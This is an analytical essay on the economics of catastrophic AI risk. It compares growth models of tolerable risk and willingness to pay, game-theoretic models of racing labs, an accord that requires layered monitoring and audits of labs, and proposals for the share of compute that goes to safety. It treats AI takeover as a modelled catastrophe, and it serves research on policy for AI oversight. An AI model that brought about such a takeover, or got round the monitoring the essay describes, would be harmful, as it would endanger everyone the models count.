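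These answers depend heavily on θ, the number economists use to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so getting richer always remains worthwhile. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and satisfaction has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, because most studies of people's behaviour find values above 1. With θ at 1, their planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction.

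### Where the 0.28 percent comes from

The threshold is so low because, in this calculation, people today already have about 99.5 percent of the satisfaction that unlimited wealth could give them. Gaining the remaining half a percent isn't worth much risk of death.

That starting point is hard to believe. The formula needs a level of consumption at which life is worth nothing, and the published thresholds fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that much. The 47,000 appears to be a year's consumption in dollars, which would mean that life becomes worth living at one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, the same ratio makes a year of life worth as much as 430 years of consumption. Estimates based on what people pay for safety put the value at four or five years of consumption.

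The table shows how the tolerable risk changes if we value a year of life at four years of consumption and keep everything else the same.

| θ | Value of a year of life in the published version (years of consumption) | Tolerable risk as published | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth four years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 11% |

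So the 0.28 percent threshold shouldn't carry much weight. A planner with ordinary values would accept far more risk for 30 percent growth forever if the only alternative were to give up such AI permanently. But a planner who could wait a few years to make the AI safer would be much less willing to take that risk, and Growiec and Prettner leave that option out.

### What willingness to pay can show

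Growiec and Prettner's second result holds up better after the correction. It assumes that society can't stop AI development but could pay to make it safe. They calculate the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. They do this only for θ = 1, which they regard as cautious, and find that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

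They also test a much lower level of risk, which they link to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. People would still pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year, and 25 percent in the main case. If a year of life is worth four years of consumption, these figures fall to about 5 percent and 18 percent, which would still be enormous sums.

But the risk of about 2 percent in this calculation assumes that an AI takeover has already happened. LeCun's estimate of the overall risk is below 0.01 percent, and Growiec and Prettner match it by assuming that a takeover has only a 0.5 percent chance. Under that assumption, willingness to pay falls from 25 percent of consumption to about 0.14 percent. That is still roughly $100 billion a year worldwide, at least ten times current spending on AI safety.

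Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They cite spending of about $50 million in 2020, but the world probably spent between $1 billion and $10 billion in 2026. Using the newer figure barely narrows the gap between spending and 10 percent of world consumption, which is about $7 trillion. The 2025 version of their abstract called current efforts "vastly insufficient", and the 2026 version drops "vastly".

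The bigger problem is that Growiec and Prettner's model doesn't describe what safety spending achieves. Someone with an incurable disease might give up half their income for a cure, but spending that money on treatments that don't work would be a waste. Similarly, the model can show that eliminating the risk from AI would be worth a great deal, but not that safety spending would eliminate it.

We can still use their figures to calculate how effective the spending would have to be. World consumption is about $72 trillion a year, so another $10 billion a year is 0.014 percent of it. If the risk is 2 percent, spending that much every year is worthwhile if it removes one part in 2,000 of the risk. With the overall risk they attribute to LeCun, it would have to remove about a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at a few percent can therefore support a large increase in funding even if they expect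 safety research to remove very little of the risk, but someone who agrees with LeCun would have to expect it to remove a much larger share.

### The time of perils

In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth is the reward for taking a risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that growth can also make people safer. They consider every technology that could end civilisation, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and ask whether humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends once people learn to manage their technology.

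The hazard is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity has to pass through a stage where the hazard is 0.2 percent a year. If that stage lasts 30 years, the total risk is about 6 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 15 years and the risk is about 3 percent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the hazard would never fall and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

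This helps only if the hazard eventually falls, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth gives people a reason to reduce it. As people get richer, they care less about an extra dollar of consumption and more about staying alive to enjoy their wealth. With θ at 1.5, if a year of life is worth four years of consumption today, it will be worth ten once people consume four times as much. A planner therefore accepts risky technologies while society is poor and pays to control them once it is rich, so the hazard rises and then falls.

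Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the argument tied the hazard to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, that the most worrying risks probably come from technology instead. In the 2024 version the hazard depends on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers him. The argument still depends on extra consumption losing value as people get richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) instead values each unit of AI services equally at every date, so growth doesn't make safety more valuable relative to those services in the same way.

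Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate their model with a hazard that reaches 0.1 percent a year today. In this example, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ahead ten years would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points. The planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, a feature of the model that they call potentially unappealing. This doesn't mean current spending is too high, because they chose some of the numbers to make the graph clear.

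The result of zero spending depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk. In the illustration, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by only 2 percent. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a much higher effectiveness from the estimates of Shulman and Thornley, who expect $400 billion to remove about a twentieth of the risk over ten years. If we put that effectiveness into the model, the planner gives up about 3 percent of consumption today. This applies the formula well beyond the spending levels that anyone has studied, but it shows that the same model can imply optimal spending of either zero or trillions of dollars.

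### Does faster growth make AI safer?

The argument for speed is weaker for AI than for technology in general, because the risk may come from developing a new technology, as when scientists run an experiment that could go wrong. If each experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, running them faster doesn't change the total risk, but never running the most dangerous ones lowers it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI with an "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of this kind of risk. They find that when risk arises this way, speed could raise or lower the total.

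The result also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates. With one choice of growth rates, humanity's chance of survival falls from about 14 percent to zero. AI could resemble this case, since faster progress on capabilities doesn't automatically speed up safety research and could even slow it down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, safety knowledge comes from the same compute that makes AI more powerful.

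Finally, the strongest version of the argument assumes that society already spends the right amount on safety at each moment, which is false if safety is underprovided. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reverse the result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. In the abstract of a December 2025 version, they still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a reasonable argument against stopping technology altogether, but it gives little support for a lab releasing its next model sooner.

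### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley use the method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution, rather than a growth model. They aim to show that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

They take most of their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85 percent per decade. Since more than half of humanity would die in such a catastrophe, an American's risk of dying in one over the next ten years is about 1 percent, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

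About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Counting only them lowers the cautious estimate of the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction five times as large more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. Also using a standard value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

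They argue that giving enormous weight to future generations would add little to this, because voters wouldn't accept the sacrifices it could require and the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway. Each measure also makes the others less useful. Suppose a dangerous germ has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

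Their case for AI safety spending in particular is less direct. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise would go to preventing pandemics, and they think this spending would pay for itself by preventing another Covid. AI safety would get at most $10 billion over the decade, and they don't estimate how much of the total risk reduction would come from it.

But we can test the AI part separately. Their cautious figures imply that $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0016 percentage points. They put AI risk at about 1 percent per decade, so the money would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. The first $10 billion spent on a neglected problem seems likely to achieve this.

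It is harder to judge whether this is true of the next $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, and their proposal comes to $1 billion a year. Worldwide spending on AI safety has probably passed $1 billion a year, mostly from labs and philanthropists. The US government hasn't come close, since NIST spends at most $55 million a year on AI research and measurement. Their figures therefore support more public spending if the government can still find measures that pass the test, but they don't show that the world is spending far below the optimum.

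### How much of the agreement is independent?

| Analysis | Assumed risk | Who counts | What spending buys | Implied optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1% from AI, once in ten years | Americans alive today | A year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75% | 15.8% of GDP a year as published, zero with corrected units |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2% after an AI takeover (their low case) | Present and future people, with the future discounted | Not modelled | None. People would pay 25% of consumption a year to remove the whole risk |
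| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 0.1% a year from all technologies | Present and future people, with the future discounted | Giving up 1% of consumption cuts the hazard by 2% | Zero until about 2049, or about 3% of consumption now with Shulman and Thornley's effectiveness |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% per decade from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | Americans, mostly those alive today | $400 billion cuts the risk by at least 0.1 points | At least $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI |

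In all four models, a catastrophe would be so bad that even a small chance of it justifies a large sacrifice, if the sacrifice works. This result follows almost entirely from a high value of life. Jones takes his value from the range that US agencies use, as do Shulman and Thornley. Trammell and Aschenbrenner match theirs to a study that Jones co-wrote, and Growiec and Prettner end up with a higher one. Good evidence supports a high value of life, but because all four models rely on it, their agreement doesn't amount to four independent pieces of evidence.

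The risk estimates come from more varied sources. Jones draws on experts' views of AI, while Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a figure from a 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The estimates are about 1 or 2 percent per decade, but they cover different dangers and all depend on judgment, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

There are only two independent estimates of what spending on AI safety would achieve, one from Jones and one from Shulman and Thornley, and they differ by a factor of at least 25. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Shulman and Thornley's estimate, and Growiec and Prettner don't give one.

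## How much of the shortfall does competition between labs explain?

Jones and the other economists discussed so far ask what a single decision-maker should do. Models of racing labs instead assume several companies that each want to build very powerful AI first. Economists use these models to work out how much faster and less safely the companies develop AI than they would if they decided together.

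Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

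Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader picks a safety level s. The second team can overtake it by choosing a level just under s − Δ, and winning that way is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. So the leader stays ahead only if

s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. A smaller lead or greater enmity raises that chance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes a race to the bottom in which each firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to do the same.

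Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even their own. A commenter in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, doubted the claim about a team's own capabilities, because a lab's leaders may become much more careful once they believe their current work could be an existential threat. Nobody can measure capability or enmity on the model's scales, so it can be used to predict whether the risk rises or falls, but not by how much.

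### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each lab divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a lab's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If more labs share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of labs, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for the winner too.

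A stripped-down model of our own, with made-up numbers, reproduces both results. Each of n labs puts a share a of its resources into speed, and its chance of winning is proportional to a². The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability a. A safe win is worth W to the winner, and a disaster costs every lab D, whoever caused it. If its rivals all choose a, a lab that chooses b and wins with probability p expects

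p × (1 − b) × W − (p × b + (1 − p) × a) × D

When no lab wants to change its choice, they all choose the same share, which satisfies

a / (1 − a) = 2 × (n − 1) / n × W / (W + D)

The factor (n − 1) / n measures the effect of competition. It is zero for a single lab, one half for two labs, and close to one for many. Reaching AGI is worth (1 − a) × W − a × D to the winner. The table shows the case where each lab's loss from a disaster is three times the value of the prize.

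| Number of labs | Share of resources spent on speed (and chance of disaster) | Value of reaching AGI first, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

The critical number of labs here is three. With four, winning brings an expected loss, but dropping out is worse. A lab that stays in expects to lose 0.64 times the prize, while one that quits expects to lose 0.82 times the prize because its rivals may cause the disaster anyway. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

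The critical number also matters for policies that limit resources such as compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each lab more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more or less dangerous depending on whether the number of labs exceeds the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few labs, because each lab can then put more into both speed and safety.

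*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe causes each of them the same loss, D, whichever one deploys first, so D cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either rival, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

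This assumes that second place is worth almost nothing and that neither lab can make its AI safer than the other's. In the simplified model above, the gain from winning more often doesn't depend on D, but spending more on speed still makes a disaster more likely, so a larger D does make a lab more careful.

Adding competitors can make a race less reckless. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two players, but the equilibrium becomes less reckless as more join. Polborn also co-authored the AGI race model, which reaches the opposite result from different assumptions about how the race works. Neither paper shows which assumptions fit the AI industry.

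### Gan's takeoff model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how competition between labs affects the length of the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that binds them all. By this standard, the racing labs' takeoff period is 51 months too short.

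A lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

hazard = (danger of using the current AI + danger of each new advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Both dangers grow as AI becomes more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which builds up month by month. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. A lab that goes slower reaches each dangerous stage with more knowledge but also spends longer there. If safety research added no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

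Gan calls the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. It gets smaller as labs slow down, so each decision-maker slows down until the value of a month falls to some minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. Under a common rule, the only cost of waiting is that the labs' profits arrive later. Gan discounts these by 0.25 percent a month, so the hurdle is

r = 0.25% a month

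For a racing lab, the hurdle is

N × (r + κ × π × (N − 1) / N) = 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3% a month

N is the number of labs, and π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to whichever lab wins commercial leadership, which Gan sets at one half. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level.

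Two forces therefore raise the hurdle. The first is the contest, which adds 2.5 percentage points inside the brackets because a lab that arrives a month earlier takes some of the expected prize from its rivals. That gain is worth nothing to the three labs together, since one of them wins the prize in any case. The second is an externality. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it requires three times as large a reduction before it will wait.

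| Who decides, and what they count | Hurdle (per month) | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs, both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs, contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing labs, externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

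(The 37 months comes from putting 3.1 percent into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Research would continue even at a share of 0.06 percent. Gan assumes that the labs' compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months that share is more compute than a lab's entire stock at the start. Governments or labs might refuse to wait that long. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the best rule uses 7.7 percent of compute for research and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

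### How much is due to each force?

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and then removing the contest lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest seems to explain only 39 percent.

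Both calculations are correct. They differ because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. A lab that counts a third of the hazard triples the weight it gives to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Removing either force therefore removes most of the other's effect, so most of the reduction in risk is attributed to whichever force is removed first. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent for the contest, but averaging is a convention for dividing the reduction between the two forces. A policy that dealt with only one of them could still remove most of the risk.

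The contest's share of the gap also depends on how dangerous the takeoff period is. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the race instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first, 20 percent if removed second, and 44 percent on average. A common rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent.

### A scenario, not a forecast

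Gan assumes both the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking them and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The model therefore shows that if labs race this hard, discounting and the externality are too weak to fully explain it, and the contest must account for the rest. It can't be evidence that labs do race this hard, because Gan assumes that they do.

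The results depend heavily on how strongly the labs compete. If a head start helped half as much, the labs would use 8 percent of their compute for research and take 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it helped twice as much, they would use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 percent. With two labs instead of three, the chance is 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent.

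The method fails for some inputs. If the takeoff period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would make labs choose a research share of exactly 50 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but anyone who thinks the risk is that low even in a full-speed takeoff can't use Gan's breakdown.

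The common rule does better than the race in every case Gan reports. The exact number of months deserves much less confidence.

### More safety research without less speed

In the race model, safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, not far from the rough, narrowly defined estimate of 3.6 percent for Anthropic. Gan then asks what would happen if every lab had to devote a higher share to safety but could still choose its speed.

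| Safety share imposed on every lab | Research share the racing labs choose | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much compute for safety removes 21 percentage points of risk, but a common rule on speed removes about 69 without any extra safety compute. Part of the reason is that labs respond to safer AI by going faster. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that if the labs had kept their old research share, a safety share of 25 percent would have cut the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent. Their speeding up cancels about a quarter of that reduction.

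The model probably overstates this response. A lab that puts 25 percent of its compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research has none left to serve customers. This doesn't matter to the labs in Gan's model, because their objective excludes revenue during the takeoff period. A real lab needs that revenue to pay for its compute, so it couldn't speed up by nearly as much, and the safety requirement would work better than the table suggests. How well it works also depends on the returns to safety research, which Gan assumes.

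### What the labs would choose together

Gan's common rule maximises the joint value of the labs. It isn't the social optimum, because it ignores everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which favour a slower pace, and the benefits customers lose while they wait for better AI, which favour a faster one.

A rough calculation suggests which matters more. Suppose the AI at the end of the takeoff period would double everyone's consumption. With a month of delay, each person would lose the equivalent of a month of today's consumption. Jones values the rest of a person's life at about 180 years of consumption, so this loss is about 0.05 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. The planner's hurdle would therefore be about 0.05 percent a month, lower than the 0.25 percent that the labs would use together, and the planner would go even slower. This estimate leaves out the lives that more capable AI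 might save, and it would change if AI made people many times richer.

The common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk and leaves 6, so going even slower could remove at most 6 more. In Gan's scenario, then, the labs' failure to act together explains almost all of the excess risk. But in the earlier example of three labs facing a $1 trillion disaster, a perfect agreement among them closed only a quarter of the gap.

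The results differ because the labs face different losses. In the earlier example, they together bore 15 percent of the harm and paid the full cost of safety. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys everything the labs own, and waiting costs them only a little interest. Counting the revenue they would lose by waiting doesn't change this much. The lost revenue would have to raise the cost of delay elevenfold, to 2.75 percent of a lab's value each month, before a common rule left a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. For a lab worth $1 trillion, that is $27.5 billion a month, about ten times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

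Competition can explain most of the shortfall for disasters that would destroy the labs along with everyone else, provided the labs believe the danger is real. It explains much less of the shortfall for a disaster that would kill a million people but that the industry would survive.

### When would labs slow down by themselves?

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. If one lab slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single lab can achieve, because in their model a credible promise to go slower makes competitors slow down too.

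Gan finds one other way to reach the common pace, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take the whole hazard into account, because its research would move all of them forward together. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

Real labs can also watch each other and react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but once it is above, both firms face a hazard that can rise with its distance from the threshold. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its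 profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

The result depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety, each gives up half of its own 20 percent but avoids half of the 10 percent damage from its rival, so slowing down lowers its annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If only one firm slows down, it gives up the same amount but avoids none of the damage, so its growth falls by 10 points.

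If racing carries a hazard below 5 percent a year, the firms race, and no promise to keep pace with safety would last. Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and restraint are stable. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races. Above 10 percent, permanent racing isn't stable, because a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't. (Since the hazard grows during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would hurt a racing firm's profits equally.)

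For comparison, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92 percent a year. With safety still advancing at half speed, permanent racing would be stable at that level only if a lab's own progress multiplied its profits more than sixfold each year. But a lab whose leaders put the hazard at 1 percent a year would race even with the modest profits in the example. Labs' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as how fiercely they compete.

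Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, because labs then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. Safety research by universities and charities could therefore help labs slow down as well as make their AI safer. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, so their model explains when labs go too fast but not how much they spend on safety.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time can build a lead before its rival reacts. For moderate hazards, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint breaks down if this delay is too long. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that firms that stop can't start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both always stop after limited progress, unless profits outweigh the risk at every level of technology. If they find out slowly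 enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

The labs' leaders have described their situation in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh also report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support soon after Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

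### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The agreement is voluntary (Basu 2026; Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

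The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour, a team that checks whether this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and every lab still gains as much from going faster. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this. The audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. With the 25 percent safety share that Gan uses as an illustration, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. This overstates the accord's likely effect, since it doesn't require any lab to spend more on safety.

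Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that labs don't respond to what they learn about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, an outside auditor could help labs slow down by showing each lab the others' progress with little delay. But Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. If labs never see each other's results, the audits can't give any of them the assurance it would need to slow down first.

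## What share of a lab's compute should go to safety?

The White House Accord sets no minimum for safety effort, but several groups of researchers have proposed one. Their figures range from about a tenth of a lab's compute to a third of its research budget. Only one of these figures comes from a formal model, in which the acceptable cost to customers is an input.

### A third of the research budget

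The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the figure that October, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

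The target covers interpretability, methods for catching false but convincing answers, ways to keep models predictable in unfamiliar situations, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and work on reducing bias. It is a share of money, and much of this research may need people more than chips. Bengio and colleagues point out that training bigger models with more compute can improve capabilities but can't solve these problems on its own.

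They don't derive the figure of a third. The only work they cite for it is a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and their only argument about size is that safety funding should be "comparable" to capability funding. A third for safety fits that standard if capabilities also get about a third and the remainder goes to something else, such as product development. If the other two-thirds all go to capability research, it still gets twice as much as safety.

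A second group of scientists, who had met near Oxford, asked for the same fraction that month in a statement included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted labs to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. Their statement doesn't include a calculation either. Six people, including Bengio, signed both documents, so the second is weak evidence that the first got the number right.

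Whether a lab already meets the target depends on what counts as safety work. In the earlier example of how a lab might divide its compute, safety's share of R&D and classifier compute was 6 percent on a narrow definition and 33 percent with misuse classifiers and mixed projects included. Bengio and colleagues list topics broadly enough that the higher count may be closer to what they meant, in which case the lab could meet the target without changing anything.

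### A quarter of all compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests legal minimums for the share of compute that labs devote to certain uses. In its main example, a lab has to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. The rule is meant to slow AI progress, so it leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

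Labs would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of its code. A lab that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so regulators wouldn't need to decide which projects are really about safety. But labs may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less relevant. A lab could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits.

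The AI Futures Project would first require labs to use at least around 5 percent of their compute for safety, low enough to do little harm if labs used it all for capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress. The proposal doesn't explain why it should stop at 25 percent instead of 15 or 40. The group would also set a minimum share for serving customers, which would slow capability research on its own if it were high enough. It combines the two minimums to balance feasibility and safety. So the 25 percent is partly a choice about what labs should do with chips they can no longer use for capability research.

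*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), also arrives at 25 percent, by analogy with nuclear power. Safety makes up roughly 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, and ptd takes the midpoint. The 205 is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. If the danger doubles every five points, as ptd assumes, a model at 205 is about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far did $3 billion to $6 billion in damage. An attack 150 times as damaging would do $440 billion to $880 billion, comparable to the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion.

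ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The analogy has a bigger problem, because the share of a nuclear plant's cost that goes to safety depends on what reactors need and what regulators demand. It says nothing about whether another dollar of AI safety research would be worth its cost.

### A cap on risk instead of a share

The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each lab would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a monthly maximum. A lab could meet the limit with more safety research, slower progress, closer monitoring or a safer but less efficient kind of model, so the regulator wouldn't have to know the best share of compute to spend on safety.

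The group illustrates this with numbers given only "for the sake of example". It supposes that the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading labs, the group says, a 40 percent risk means an average of roughly 1 percent per lab per month.

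We can check the last step. Three labs that each run a 1 percent risk for 18 months have a combined risk of

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

That is close to 40 percent, but a cap that works by slowing labs down would lengthen the takeoff period. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If the labs used that year and takeoff lasted 30 months, the same cap would allow a 60 percent risk. To keep the total at 40 percent, the limit would have to be about 0.6 percent a month.

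The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an assumption, so the example isn't evidence that a risk cap would work this well. The AI Futures Project also warns that a cap might not encourage enough long-term safety research, because labs could concentrate on keeping this month's risk low. That is a serious weakness if labs underinvest most in long-term research, but a minimum safety share could make up for it.

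### Moving compute out of capability research

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, proposed that labs publish their compute use, have an auditor verify it, and then shift compute away from capability research. Their illustration shows a lab before and after the shift.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the lab also trains on | 2% | about 1% |
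| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
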